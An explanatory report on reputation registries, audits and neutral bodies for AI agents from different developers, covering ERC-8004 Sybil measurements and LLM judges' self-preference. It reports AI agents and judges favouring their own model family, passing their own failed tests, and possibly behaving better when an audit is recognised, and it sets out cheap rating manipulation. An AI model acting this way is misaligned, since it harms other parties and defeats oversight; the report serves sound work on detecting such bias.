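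### What the models ask of a registry

| Requirement | Model that supports it | What the model assumes about errors and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate individual agents | Kawakatsu and colleagues | Errors of 2%; help worth three times its cost; cheap lookups |
| Rate individual agents | Stewart and Raihani | Help worth 5 to 20 times its cost; remembering individuals costs more than remembering groups |
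| One record for all developers | Nakamura and Masuda | Rare, independent rating errors; free access to ratings |
| One record for all developers | Whitaker and colleagues | Help costs 70% of its benefit; most dealings are with outsiders |
| One rule for all ratings | Pires and colleagues | Errors of 1%; help worth five times its cost |
| More than one observer | Radzvilavicius and colleagues | Errors of 2%; help worth five times its cost |

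The models give more direct support for a record that agents from every developer can read than for one they can all write to. In most of them, a single impartial observer would be enough. The reasons to let every developer's agents write to the registry are that no single developer sees all the dealings, and that reports from different families are less likely to share the same errors and biases. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, notes that classic models often assume central monitoring and unchanging rules, which makes them hard to apply to decentralised systems. Observers in the models above also make only honest mistakes and gain nothing from a false report, whereas an agent rating a competitor may gain a good deal from one.

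### When the shared record is wrong

A false report in one agent's private notes loses the victim one partner, but in a shared registry it can lose the victim every partner at once. Nakamura and Masuda's groups have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an observer's mistake reaches every member of its group.

Sharing still does better in the models, because a mistake that everyone shares does not spread to other agents. Under simple standing or stern judging, agents that refuse to cooperate with the wrongly rated agent keep their good ratings, because the shared record lists that agent as bad. When only some agents hold the mistaken rating, those who refuse lose standing with the rest, and the disagreement spreads, as it did between the Claude and Gemini records. A shared mistake therefore does less damage to cooperation overall but more to the wrongly rated agent. Whether that is acceptable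 depends partly on how quickly that agent can recover.

An agent can easily recover its reputation in the models, where each new act replaces the old rating. Recovery could be slow in a registry that keeps every report, especially for newcomers. If partners demand that 70 per cent of an agent's recorded dealings be honest, an agent with five honest dealings falls below the threshold after three false reports (5/8 is 62.5 per cent), whereas an agent with 50 falls below it only after 22. An agent below the threshold cannot easily earn new entries because nobody will deal with it. A registry could reduce the risk by giving old reports less weight, by requiring evidence such as a receipt that both sides have signed, and by keeping open the small deals through which newcomers start.

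Biased reports can bring back the favouritism that the registry was meant to replace. Suppose agents of one family write 60 per cent of all reports and record a quarter of their rivals' honest dealings as dishonest. A rival agent that is honest 95 per cent of the time will then have a recorded honesty rate of about 81 per cent (0.95 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.25)). A partner that requires at least 85 per cent will refuse it but accept an equally honest agent from the dominant family. This can happen even if the partner has no preference between families and does not know which one either agent belongs to.

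The registry's operator could look for this pattern by comparing reports by the family of the agent that wrote them. The operator would need to know every agent's origin, even if other agents did not. In the example, the rival agent's honesty score would be about 71 per cent in the dominant family's reports and 95 per cent in everyone else's. This gap could mean either that the reports were biased or that the agent cheated that family more often. To find out which, someone would have to check a sample of the disputed dealings against the signed receipts.

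## What happened when open reputation registries for agents were built?

By September 2026, the largest open reputation registry for AI agents held about half a million feedback entries. Almost none of the entries written by May came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent it rated. The registry follows ERC-8004, a standard for programs that run on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate one, so agents from different companies can in principle look each other up without trusting a central operator.

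### One agent, from registration to feedback

Suppose a firm builds an agent that translates contracts and wants other companies' agents to hire it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe the steps it would go through:

1. The firm uses its blockchain account to register the agent in the Identity Registry, which issues a numbered token. The number is the agent's persistent identifier. The firm can transfer the token to somebody else, and the agent's record goes with it.
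2. The firm links the token to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other agents can reach it. It can also leave the link empty.
3. A client's agent finds the translator and requests its average score from the Reputation Registry. It has to list the reviewers whose scores it wants to include, and it can restrict the average to one type of score.
4. The client's agent pays for a translation, for example through x402, a protocol that lets software pay a web service in digital dollars as part of an ordinary request.
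5. The client's agent submits a score, up to two tags such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to a file with evidence of the deal. The registry's code checks only that the reviewer is not the agent's owner or authorised operator. The client can later revoke the entry, which stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply.

A third registry, the Validation Registry, is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as a repeat of the task by someone who loses a deposit if they report falsely. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it as of 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Chain or Base, the three blockchains they studied.

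A feedback entry does not record the client's own standing. The better rating rules in the evolutionary models depend on that information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

### Many registrations, few reviewers

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registrations by 321,100 accounts on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. Over the same period, 21,872 accounts wrote 505,567 feedback entries. On BNB Chain, 108 accounts wrote 29,626 entries, and on Gnosis, a smaller chain, one account wrote every entry.

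Xiong and colleagues had counted 29,444 entries on BNB Chain by 13 May. If the two teams counted in the same way, reviewers there added fewer than 200 entries over the next three and a half months, while the number of registered agents rose from 90,145 to 324,450. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how much agents use the reputation system.

Many registrations also don't correspond to working agents. On BNB Chain, almost every account registered one agent, which Shen and colleagues think is consistent with people hoping to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 accounts registered about 33 agents each. A limit on registrations per account would restrict the Avalanche accounts but not the BNB Chain ones. But registering many agents from one account can be legitimate, since some platforms register agents for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received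 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts.

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback record on the three chains they studied, from launch to 13 May 2026, and downloaded the files the records linked to.

| To 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
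| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Entries written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep any feedback without flagged reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

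An entry counted as having evidence if its file named a payment or a task, so entries from honest reviewers who attached no file counted as having none. To allow for this, the team also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the entries. This check was generous because it included payments to any recipient.

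### Suspected Sybil reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to gain influence or fake a reputation. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a new account and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

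Removing the flagged reviewers leaves only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents with any feedback. Among these agents, the flagged reviewers had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Chain.

Accounts funded from the same source don't necessarily belong to one person. Two strangers who buy their first coins from the same exchange could share a funder, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. It may also miss an attacker who funds each account separately. But the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion that one person controlled many accounts. In the largest groups, accounts moved through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same tags. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

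Manipulating a score costs very little. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and a client hires only agents with an average of at least *t*. Even if no rating can exceed 100, an attacker can lift the agent to that threshold by adding

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with 10 ratings and an average of 80 needs 10 more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, and the median agent in Xiong's data needed only one. Submitting it cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.3 cents on Base. The same method can hurt a competitor. If an agent has four ratings that average 95, a single zero lowers its average to 76.

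ERC-8004 doesn't limit ratings to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with an average of 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Reviewers also use the same field for different quantities. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded revenue, and on Ethereum some reviewers rated agents out of 5 while others used the same tag to rate them out of 100. A client that averages everything may therefore treat 4 out of 5 as 4 out of 100.

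The standard's designers expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores, so that clients would not rely on the raw average. One company, Helixa, already calculates its own score for agents on Base. But such a service still has to work from the registry's entries, and most of those on BNB Chain and Base come from suspected Sybils.

### Why replaceable identities break reputation

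Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick set out the underlying problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They modelled a large population whose members meet at random, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and occasionally make mistakes. Players can change names at any time, so one that has cheated can return under a new name and be indistinguishable from a real newcomer.

Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. A player that cheats and then changes its name is treated as a newcomer again. If cheating gains a player 10, newcomers must lose at least 10 to deter it, and honest newcomers lose the same amount. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement could achieve much more cooperation.

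They considered two ways to spare newcomers from initial distrust. One is an entry fee, which lets established players trust newcomers at once but keeps out those who would earn too little to cover it. The other is to give each player a free identifier that they cannot replace, which need not reveal who they are. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can create as many copies of an agent as it likes.

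Identities that are easy to replace may also encourage favouritism by origin. If a new agent's blank record could belong to a cheat who has returned under a new identity, a partner has more reason to look for other clues, and the name of a familiar model family is easy to find.

### When an agent gains by spending its reputation

A good reputation brings an agent more business, but also more client money that it could take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period whether to serve its clients honestly or to take their money and start again with a poor reputation.

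Their model is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. Suppose clients entrust the agent with an amount *v* in each period, and it earns a share *f* of this as a fee. If it cheats, it takes a share *θ* of *v*, pays a cost *κ* to re-enter the market, and from then on attracts only a small amount *v*₀ per period. The agent values income in the next period at a fraction *β* of the same income now. Staying honest is better if

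*fv*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *θv* − *κ* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*)

The left side is the value of all future fees. The right side is the money taken, minus the cost of re-entry, plus the fees the new identity will earn.

Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples include a fee of 6 per cent, a share of 70 per cent that the agent can take, and *β* = 0.9. If re-entry costs $50 and a new identity attracts $10 per period, these figures give the following results:

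- An agent that handles $300 per period gains $180 by staying honest and about $165 by cheating, so it stays honest.
- An agent that handles $1,000 gains $600 by staying honest and about $655 by cheating, so it cheats.

The two options are equal at about $446. Below that amount, the cost of starting again protects clients. Above it, the agent gains more by cheating, even though it loses the reputation it has built up, so the agent with the longer and better record is the one that cheats.

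The result depends on whether the future fees on each extra dollar, *f*/(1 − *β*), are worth more than the share the agent can take. In this example they are worth 60 cents and the agent can take 70 cents. If *β* is 0.95, they are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. Reputation therefore works best for agents that expect steady business for a long time. The formula is exact only in the limit where reputation does not change between periods, but Gatta and colleagues solved the full model on a computer and found that the formula was a close approximation when reputation changed slowly.

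They also found that cheating is more attractive when part of an agent's reputation survives it. With an average score, an agent with 1,000 ratings of 95 could cheat ten clients, get a zero from each, and still average about 94. On ERC-8004, an operator could also profit from an agent's reputation by selling its token, since the buyer would acquire the feedback too.

### What the remedies cost a newcomer

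One remedy is staking, in which an agent deposits money that it loses if it cheats. In the example above, suppose the agent handling $1,000 has to deposit $100. If that money could earn 3 per cent per period elsewhere, the deposit costs the agent $3 of its $60 fee. Staying honest is now worth $570 and cheating about $555, so the agent stays honest.

A newcomer pays little at first if the deposit grows with its business, as it does in Gatta and colleagues' model. A fixed deposit would be a much greater burden, especially for a small operator that has to borrow the money. In the model, larger deposits also hurt clients, because an honest agent gains less from attracting more business and so puts less effort into quality. If the deposit cost more than the fee, even honest operation would lose money. Staking also requires somebody to decide whether the agent cheated.

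Another remedy, which Xiong and colleagues recommend, is for each feedback entry to refer to a completed payment or a verified task, or at least for the registry to count entries with and without evidence separately. This makes it harder for a newcomer to build a first record, because work it does for free to prove itself would count only if someone verified it.

A payment is weak evidence if reviewers can pay themselves. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 payments that one x402 service handled on Base up to 1 September 2026. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent, so a fake customer could buy a genuine receipt for almost nothing. Counting only large payments would not necessarily help. On one day in December 2025, the service handled about $104,000, but at least 42 per cent of that was money it had already counted. A payment of $9,997 was split in half repeatedly as accounts passed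 it on. Giving more weight to reviewers who had paid more would therefore have been misleading.

A third remedy limits how much buyers can lose. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent sets a limit on how much money it will risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller it doesn't know only through a chain of agents that trust one another, and only up to the unused limits along that chain. The system reserves the amount of the payment along the chain until the buyer gives feedback. If the feedback is positive, the system releases the amount and adds a direct limit from buyer to seller equal to the payment. If it is negative, the system permanently removes the amount from every link in the chain.

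This protects against Sybil attacks because trust between false identities doesn't increase how much honest agents can lose to them. If honest agents have two links to an attacker's group with limits of $10 each, they can lose at most $20 at any time, whether the group contains four identities or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities, and losses stayed within the limit. An attacker could instead pose as a buyer and use negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents, but it would have to pay honest sellers first. If chains are at most four links long, each dollar it pays them can destroy at most $3 of trust.

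A new seller's first limit comes from a set of accounts that the system treats as honest, and the seller has to pay a non-refundable fee equal to that limit. A seller that pays $5 can then accept up to $5 in outstanding purchases, so a cheat that disappears with a $5 payment gains nothing. An honest seller with a profit margin of 6 per cent would need about $83 of sales to recover the fee. The system also charges for checking each payment, usually between 4 and 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, which is at least 30 times the median x402 payment in Shen's data. Cheaper blockchains would narrow that difference, but the system seems better suited to larger purchases.

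These limits reduce the share a seller can take by cheating, *θ*, and so raise the level of business at which cheating becomes profitable. They do not remove the temptation Gatta and colleagues describe, because a seller that has earned high limits through honest work can still cheat everyone whose payments are outstanding.

### Open, company-run and federated registries

A company could run a registry for its own marketplace, as online shops run their own review systems. A federated registry would fall between a company registry and an open one. Several organisations, such as model developers and payment firms, would keep a joint record under common rules and decide together who could join. Xiong's and Shen's teams measured only open registries, so the comparison with the other types relies on reasoning about how each would work.

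| Registry | Does it record origin? | Who may write? | How could favouritism enter the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Not in a separate field, though owners can mention it | Any account except the agent's owner or operator | Reviewers can favour their own family without having dealt with the agent |
| AgentValve | Not in a separate field | The buyer and seller in a payment | Buyers can give more trust to sellers from their own family |
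| Company-run | If the company requires it | Whoever the company allows, such as verified customers | Through customers' reviews, or through the company's own interests |
| Federated | If the members agree to require it | Whoever the members allow | Through reviews, or through a dominant member's influence on the rules |

A company can verify businesses, keep their histories and exclude those that cheat, which makes it harder to replace an identity. As Gatta and colleagues note, misconduct can then lead to legal liability. But the company may be a model developer whose own agents compete in the marketplace. A federated registry could limit this conflict of interest if members could check one another's records, but a newcomer would have to satisfy the members before it could build any reputation. If all members required similar documents, a small developer might find the federated registry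 harder to enter than an open one.

The remedies against Sybil attacks would not remove favouritism, because a biased reviewer can be a real, paying customer. For example, a Sybil filter would not flag Claude agents that work for thousands of separate firms, because they share no source of funding. Their reviews could still lower rivals' scores, as biased reports did in the earlier example of a dominant family.

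Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median or a similar measure, which a few extreme scores cannot distort. But if one model family writes most of the reviews, the median could increase the bias. Suppose Claude agents write 60 per cent of the reviews and, for work of equal quality, give other Claude agents 95 and everyone else 85, while all other reviewers give everyone 90. The averages are 93 for a Claude agent and 87 for a competitor, but the medians are 95 and 85, because Claude agents write more than half the reviews. If they wrote only 40 per cent, both medians would be 90, with no bias. The best way to calculate a score therefore depends partly on the share of reviews that one family writes.

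In AgentValve, the same bias would affect which payments could go through. If Claude buyers gave Claude sellers positive feedback more readily, trust would build up among Claude agents, and a Gemini seller that did equally good work would have fewer chains through which customers could pay it.

No study here, including Xiong's and Shen's, compared the scores that reviewers gave to their own model family with those they gave to others. ERC-8004 doesn't reliably record an agent's origin, so researchers would have to get it elsewhere, perhaps from credentials that tie an agent to its developer. They would also have little genuine feedback to study, because only about 900 of the 155,300 entries in Xiong's data included any evidence of a payment or task.

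## Can a neutral body stop agents from favouring their own side?

A neutral body could deter favouritism that its tests can detect. One experiment suggests that agents cooperate far more under rules that bind everyone. The body would have to avoid relying on a single AI judge, because language models tend to prefer their own output. No public authority appears to have a specific power to penalise a developer whose agents favour their own side.

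The remedies for reputation registries already depend on a neutral body to decide whether an agent loses its deposit and to check disputed reports against the receipts.

Whether a body is neutral depends on who controls it, what evidence it sees and whether one rule binds everyone. Suppose a customer complains that a lender's agent offers better terms to customers whose agents run on Claude. If Anthropic ran the body, it would be judging a complaint involving its own product. If an independent body saw only the agent's explanation for each loan, it would probably find every explanation acceptable. And if the body could penalise only lenders that had joined, a biased lender could avoid penalties by not joining.

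### When a penalty deters

Let *g* be what a party gains by favouring its own side, *F* the penalty and *d* the probability that the body detects the favouritism. Favouring then earns *g* − *dF* on average, so the penalty deters it if *dF* > *g*. Wrongful penalties weaken the deterrent. If the body penalises an even-handed party with probability *e*, being even-handed costs *eF*, and the condition becomes

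(*d* − *e*)*F* > *g*

An agent's favouritism may benefit its operator, its developer or nobody. When Claude shared scarce resources with coworkers labelled as Claude, its operator bore the loss. The developer might gain if customers noticed that agents on its models received better treatment and switched to them. A penalty on the operator would then not fall on the developer, which profits.

If nobody gains from the favouritism, almost any expected penalty exceeds the gain, but the bias may continue because nobody chose it. A penalty can still help by giving the developer a reason to look for the bias and train it out. This works only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of testing and retraining.

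As Claude's explanations showed, favouritism is hard to see in any one decision, so *d* usually depends on how many decisions the body can compare. *F* is also limited. An agent owns nothing the body can confiscate, so the penalty has to fall on a firm, and a small operator may be unable to pay or may return under a new name.

The earlier donation game calculation assumed that every refusal was penalised. If the body detects only half of refusals, a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 0.5. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this lowers the similarity needed for helping to be stable from one third to one sixth, whereas a certain penalty of 1 would lower it to zero.

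### Swapping the labels

An auditor can look for favouritism by sending an agent the same request under different names. For the lender, the audit might work like this:

1. The auditor writes realistic loan applications with a range of incomes and debts.
2. It submits each application twice, once from an agent labelled as Claude and once from an agent labelled as GPT.
3. It uses a separate session for each copy, so that the lender's agent cannot compare them, and randomises their order.
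4. It compares the approval rates under the two labels.

Since only the label differs, a gap in approvals too large to be chance must come from the label. The auditor can find this gap by counting approvals, without judging whether any single loan was justified.

The number of trials depends on the size of the gap. If the two approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of trials per label is

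*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one.

| Rates under the two labels | Trials needed per label |
|---|---|
| 51% and 15%, as for Claude in the procurement setting | about 23 |
| 48% and 36%, Claude's averages over seven settings | about 260 |
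| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |

A gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates can harm many customers and still be hard to detect. A lender that handles 100,000 applications from the less favoured family of agents would turn away 5,000 customers because of the agent they used. Detecting the gap would take more than 3,000 test applications, which a lender might not tolerate if each one triggered a credit check. The auditor could test a copy of the lender's agent instead, but would need assurance that the copy had the same instructions as the one customers deal with.

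The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Sending one application 23 times would test only that application. Pairing the copies usually reduces the number needed, because differences between applicants cancel out.

An audit with enough trials detects the gap 80 per cent of the time and wrongly finds that an even-handed lender favours its own side about 2.5 per cent of the time, since half of the false alarms point the other way. To meet the deterrence condition, the penalty must therefore exceed *g*/(0.8 − 0.025), or about 1.3 times the gain. A lender that gains $50,000 would need to face a penalty of about $65,000. If the body audits only one lender in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

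The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of lenders tested. If the body tests ten even-handed lenders, the chance that it wrongly accuses at least one is about 22 per cent. A threshold ten times stricter reduces this to about 2.5 per cent but raises the number of trials needed to detect the 5-point gap from about 1,560 per label to about 2,650.

Swapping the labels on identical messages detects only favouritism that depends on labels. An agent that responds to writing style would treat those messages alike, so the auditor would also have to vary the model that writes them. An agent might also behave better if it recognised the audit, which is a reason to build the tests from real past requests.

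### Can an AI judge be neutral?

Some disputes cannot be settled by counting. If a client's agent rejects a translation and the translator's agent complains of bias, somebody has to judge whether the translation was good. When there are thousands of small disputes like this, a language model is the obvious judge.

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own text and preferred it to text by others. The models that recognised their own text more reliably also preferred it more strongly. But a judge may rate its own work highly because the work is better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues argued in *Play Favorites* (2025) that earlier methods could not distinguish better work from bias. In their study, trained human annotators rated more than 5,000 responses by nine models, and the researchers measured how much a judge's score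 for its own response exceeded the score that the human rating predicted.

In one simulated example, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the response is the judge's own. The judge gives a response that humans rate at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the response is its own and 0.40 otherwise. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own responses and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own responses, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

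Newer models show the bias as well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each, with the models' names hidden. Each answer's score is the average rank the other seven models gave it minus the rank given by the model that wrote it, so an answer ranked second by its writer and fourth on average by the others scores 2.

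All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest in GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest in Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4 per cent of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and its bias was only 0.97. A body that looked only at how often a judge chose itself would overstate the bias of Opus and find none in Qwen, whose weak answers rarely won. Ansari and colleagues measured bias against the rankings of other models and had not completed their review by doctors.

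A judge may also favour responses from other models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had a judge from each of four open-weight families compare pairs of responses, none written by the judge itself. Yi responses received 49.7 per cent of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the other three. This same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families. It persisted when the team accounted for the preferences of human raters, although those raters often disagreed with one another.

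### Names, style and familiar text

Hiding the authors' names made little difference to the bias of Ansari's judges. On 200 questions tested both ways, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Hiding labels did remove the factions in the voting games, but those agents had little else to go on, while a judge has pages of text that can give it other reasons to prefer an answer.

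In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then judged one another's choices, so no judge could favour a writing style. With authorship hidden, judges' bias towards their own choices disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. They had also excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, with at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion falling on two adjacent scores.

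The team then told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 for selections labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, whoever had made them. So a label and the text can each bias a judge on their own. Ansari's judges may have made little use of the names because some did not know which name was theirs. Model size may matter too, as *UDA* (2025) reports that showing real names lowered the self-preference of large judges and raised that of smaller ones.

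Researchers disagree about what in the text attracts a judge. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text they find easy to predict. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text. When the team added this probability to its statistical model, the association between shared family and support fell by 61 per cent. The team cautions against reading this drop as the share of the bias that familiarity causes, since something else could make a text both predictable and better liked.

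Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found evidence that familiarity does not fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. They used tasks that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test, and counted how often judges wrongly passed failed outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs on a coding benchmark, judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.9 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.7 for those it did not, which fits the explanation that judges favour outputs they recognise as their own.

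*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four earlier papers and attributes about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is right, rather than to loyalty.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Paraphrasing the evidence might help if judges favour familiar text. If uncertainty is to blame, the body would do better to ask for evidence that can be checked, such as a test result or a signed receipt. But checkable criteria alone do not make a judge neutral. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code tests as those of unrelated models. This ratio compares small error rates, since 97 per cent of its verdicts were right, but a program that ran the tests would not have had this bias.

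### Panels from several developers

A panel of models from different developers reduces each model's influence. If one judge in five adds 5 points to its own family's score, the panel's average rises by 1 point. Under majority voting, the biased judge decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly. If those four vote independently and are equally likely to favour either side, that happens 37.5 per cent of the time. A biased member therefore still matters in close cases, which are the most likely to reach a neutral body.

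Pombal's team tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family. On the coding tasks, the majority vote cut the bias towards GPT-5's output from about 20-fold to about 4-fold, and reduced the bias towards output from three of the other four families. On a second benchmark, the reductions were within the margin of error. The judges also made some of the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

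How to choose the members is less clear. *CoEval* (2026) reports that the mix of families matters more than the number of judges, while Pombal and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy mattered most and the mix much less. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, found that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people on the same cases. Three small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark. Their average agreed well with professional annotators, and only Google's judge showed notable self-preference.

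The make-up of a panel can change who wins. In Awuni's data, 18.5 per cent of outcomes changed when one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, compared with a balanced panel. A neutral body could require judges to stand aside when their own family is a party, as human judges do when they have an interest in a case. The body would need to know the origin of both parties, even if the judges and the other agents did not. It should also show judges each pair in both orders, since Awuni's judges changed their choice in 55 per cent of pairs when the order was reversed.

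### Mediators and contracts

A body could also set rules that agents accept in advance, so that less depends on judging them afterwards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The six models, each told to maximise its own points, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

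- **Repetition.** Agents played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents met a new partner in each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Each agent could let a mediator choose its move. The mediator's plan was public and depended on how many agents had delegated.
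- **Contracts.** Agents could agree on payments to one another that depended on what each did.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed designs and voted on them, and the winning design took effect.

In the team's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3, and its partner gets nothing. A mediator could cooperate if both agents delegate to it and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, an agent then earns 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting on its own. If the partner does not delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same, so an agent never does worse by delegating.

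A contract can work like a penalty. If a defector must pay its partner 2, a lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and its partner's rises from 0 to 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Without the contract, defecting against a cooperator would gain 1. Since detection is certain, any payment above 1 meets the deterrence condition.

The team reported payoffs rather than the share of cooperative moves, and rescaled them so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users move to the models that earn more.

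| Rule | All models equally common | After users move to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these rules can support full cooperation if agents expect enough further rounds, though the proof for the simpler reputation rule uses a weaker notion of stability. In practice, the reputation rules did much worse than the other rules. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and giving the agents more history did not help. Evolutionary models suggested that agents would come to follow a public panel's ratings, but the agents tested had to interpret the raw records themselves.

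The experiment did not test origin labels, so it does not show whether a mediator or a contract reduces favouritism. Both could help, because a mediator that responds only to the number of agents delegating cannot favour one family, and a contract penalises an agent as much for refusing an outsider as for refusing a member of its own family. But an agent could still offer its own family better contracts or decline to sign with others. Where agents vote on the rules, a family with a majority could also choose rules that favour itself.

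Agents under the same rules also earned different amounts. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on the rescaled measure, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56 and GPT-4o earned 0.45. Customers of one developer could therefore do worse than customers of another even without favouritism, and a body that looked only at outcomes might penalise conduct that had nothing to do with it.

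### The airline reservation rules

Regulators have faced a similar problem with flight bookings. In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked through computer systems that airlines owned, the largest being American's Sabre and United's Apollo. These travel agents mostly booked from the first screen, where the owners put their own flights. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules for these systems.

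The rules required each system to offer at least one display covering all participating airlines. The owner could not rank flights on that display by any factor directly or indirectly related to the airline's identity, and had to apply the same criteria to every airline. It also had to disclose those criteria and their weights on request, and charge airlines non-discriminatory fees.

The owners found other advantages, such as choosing criteria that looked neutral but suited their own timetables. Their systems also often gave travel agents more current seat information and easier booking for the owner's flights, which regulators called architectural bias. Airlines with code-sharing agreements could list one flight under several airlines' codes, which pushed competitors further down the screen. The Department of Transportation, which took over the rules when the Board closed, tightened them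 in 1992.

A rule for AI agents would be open to similar evasion. A lender's agent that no longer considered which model family a customer's agent belonged to could still favour applications in the format that family's agents use. The ban on indirect factors was meant to cover such substitutes, but a body enforcing it would have to examine the criteria as well as the labels, because a test that only swapped labels would not detect them.

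By the early 2000s, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and the internet gave travellers other ways to compare flights. The department let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the last of them that July. The sale of those stakes had removed the main reason for the rules, but an independent system still has a motive for bias because it can sell better positions on the screen.

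### Who could penalise a developer today?

The closest current law is the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022. It forbids large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from others. Gatekeepers must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and up to 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

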